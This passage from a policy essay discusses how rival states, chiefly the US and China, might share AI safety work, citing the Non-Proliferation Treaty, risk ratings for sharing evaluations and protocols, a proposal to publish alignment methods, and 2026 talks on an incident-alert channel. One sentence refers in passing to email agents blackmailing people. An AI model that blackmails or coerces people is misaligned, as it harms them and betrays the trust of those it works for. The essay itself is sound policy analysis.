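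Paying the laggard money would often be less reliable than sharing knowledge. A laggard that stopped research in exchange for money would fall further behind until it was no longer a threat, and the leader could then stop paying. A laggard that expects this would refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again. Stafford and Trager also find that the pact can sometimes survive when the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research, or when the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered.

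A historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons objected to a draft that only banned them from acquiring any, and won guarantees of access to civilian nuclear technology. At least 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. The evidence on civilian assistance is mixed. Several studies found that countries that received it were more likely to seek weapons, which is similar to capability spillover in AI. One of these studies also found that joining the treaty made a country less likely to start a weapons programme.

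The bargain would be hard to base on safety techniques alone. A laggard is unlikely to give up the most powerful AI in return for a way to stop its email agents from blackmailing people. The leader would also have trouble threatening to withhold a technique that it wanted its rival to use. To make the offer attractive, the leader would probably have to include commercially useful technology, which it could not publish without losing its means of enforcing the bargain.

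### Which areas suit rivals

Bucknall and colleagues look for subjects on which rival states could work together at little risk. They rate four areas of technical safety work on whether cooperation would make the most advanced AI more capable, help a rival catch up, expose other sensitive information, or give someone an opportunity to do harm.

| Area | More capable AI | Help for a rival | Exposed secrets | Opportunity for harm |
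|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Sharing them carries little risk because they mostly record what both sides already know, although states sometimes use standards to favour their own companies.

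Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. Checking reveals little if both sides agree beforehand what to check. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let countries fly over each other's territory with sensors of a fixed resolution. But an inspector who visits a data centre to count chips may also learn about its security, and a state that helps design a checking system could hide a way to cheat in it. Developing the system in the open and paying people to find flaws would reduce the risk of such cheating.

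Infrastructure includes computing power and software. A state could use a shared computing cluster to train dangerous models as well as to test safe ones. Software such as Britain's Inspect is much less sensitive because it helps people run tests without revealing a country's secrets.

Evaluations are riskier to share when they deal with weapons. To test whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, researchers may need to write down knowledge that governments want to keep secret. Testers also look for ways to get the best performance out of a model, and these can be useful in ordinary products. Telling a model to "think step by step" began as one of these methods, and some developers later built it into their models' instructions. Tests for false or biased answers are safer to share, and joint work on them could improve testing in languages that one side knows poorly.

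The ratings are the researchers' judgements, and they cover only the risks of cooperation. Cooperating in an area with minimal risk might still do little good. The ratings don't cover training methods, which directly change how a model behaves. By the paper's criteria, RLHF would probably rate poorly and the ethical-advice data well, since the data also contains no military secrets.

### Public alignment, private capabilities

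*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, a LessWrong post, predicts that governments will take over development of the most powerful AI and hide it in classified programmes. It proposes that states keep their methods for building stronger models secret but publish their alignment methods, including training code and evaluations, in enough detail for others to reproduce them. An independent authority would decide what counts as an alignment method, and international inspectors would check that states were complying.

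The post argues that keeping an alignment method secret gives a state only a temporary safety advantage, while its rivals go on using worse methods. Publishing the method makes the rivals safer and, according to the post, has no strategic downside because alignment doesn't help anyone train larger models.

This underestimates the lead a state could lose. Armed forces have little use for an AI agent that ignores orders, so a method that makes agents reliable could be very valuable in a war even if it doesn't make them more intelligent. A rival that had held back an unreliable system might then deploy it. It is less clear whether this would increase the overall danger, because very hostile states in the earlier race model were already taking so many risks that safer technology was more likely to help.

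Shared techniques could also be misused, because an aligned system does what its developers intend, and some governments intend to repress their citizens. The post warns that AI could free dictators from depending on soldiers and police who might refuse an order. A published method for making AI obedient would help dictators end that dependence. Methods for training a model to refuse harmful requests are less worrying, though a government could use similar training to make a model refuse to criticise it.

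For techniques that improve both alignment and capability, such as RLHF, the post suggests removing the details that would help a rival build stronger models, and accepting a small loss where they can't be removed. But an adopter may need those details to reproduce the method, so removing them makes it harder to adapt and could defeat the purpose of publishing.

Other methods are hard to separate from the model they were designed for. A full description of how a state controls a secret system would reveal what that system can do, just as a description of a late PAL would reveal parts of the warhead. The state could instead publish the general method and test it on an older model. Anthropic did something similar when it published detailed results for Claude Sonnet 4 after applying its new training to later models. Rivals would learn less, but they would still avoid much of the work of discovering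 the method.

According to the post, security agencies probably wouldn't publish voluntarily, and legislatures should force them to, but an American law could not make China do the same. That wouldn't always matter, since the United States benefited from safer Soviet weapons whether or not the Soviet Union shared anything. For techniques with little military value, a state could reasonably publish first without waiting for an agreement.

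### US–China talks in 2026

The American and Chinese governments began 2026 with little official cooperation on AI. They had held a dialogue in Geneva in May 2024 and agreed that November to keep decisions about using nuclear weapons under human control. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to start new talks on AI safety. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former officials expected Washington to learn about China's progress and weaknesses from the talks. China could likewise expect to learn about the United States, so both sides have reason to be careful about what they reveal.

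On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents. The two sides kept American restrictions on chip exports out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that the system would cover incidents that threaten national security, and listed mistrust and accusations of AI theft among the obstacles.

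Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy pointed out in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026). But according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026), the governments would discuss the dangers and advantages of AI, meet again in November, and open a channel for communicating about AI.

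Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that the two governments would exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and warn each other quickly about serious incidents, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Neither had committed to slowing down. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not explain who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

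This agenda is close to what RAND recommended. Incident warnings fall under protocols, the area that Bucknall and colleagues consider least risky. Exchanging testing practices could lower alignment costs more, but the governments will probably be reluctant to share tests that involve weapons or hacking.

Nothing Bessent announced covers training methods, so American and Chinese companies still learn alignment techniques from each other mainly through published work. Either government could reduce that exchange by restricting what its companies publish.
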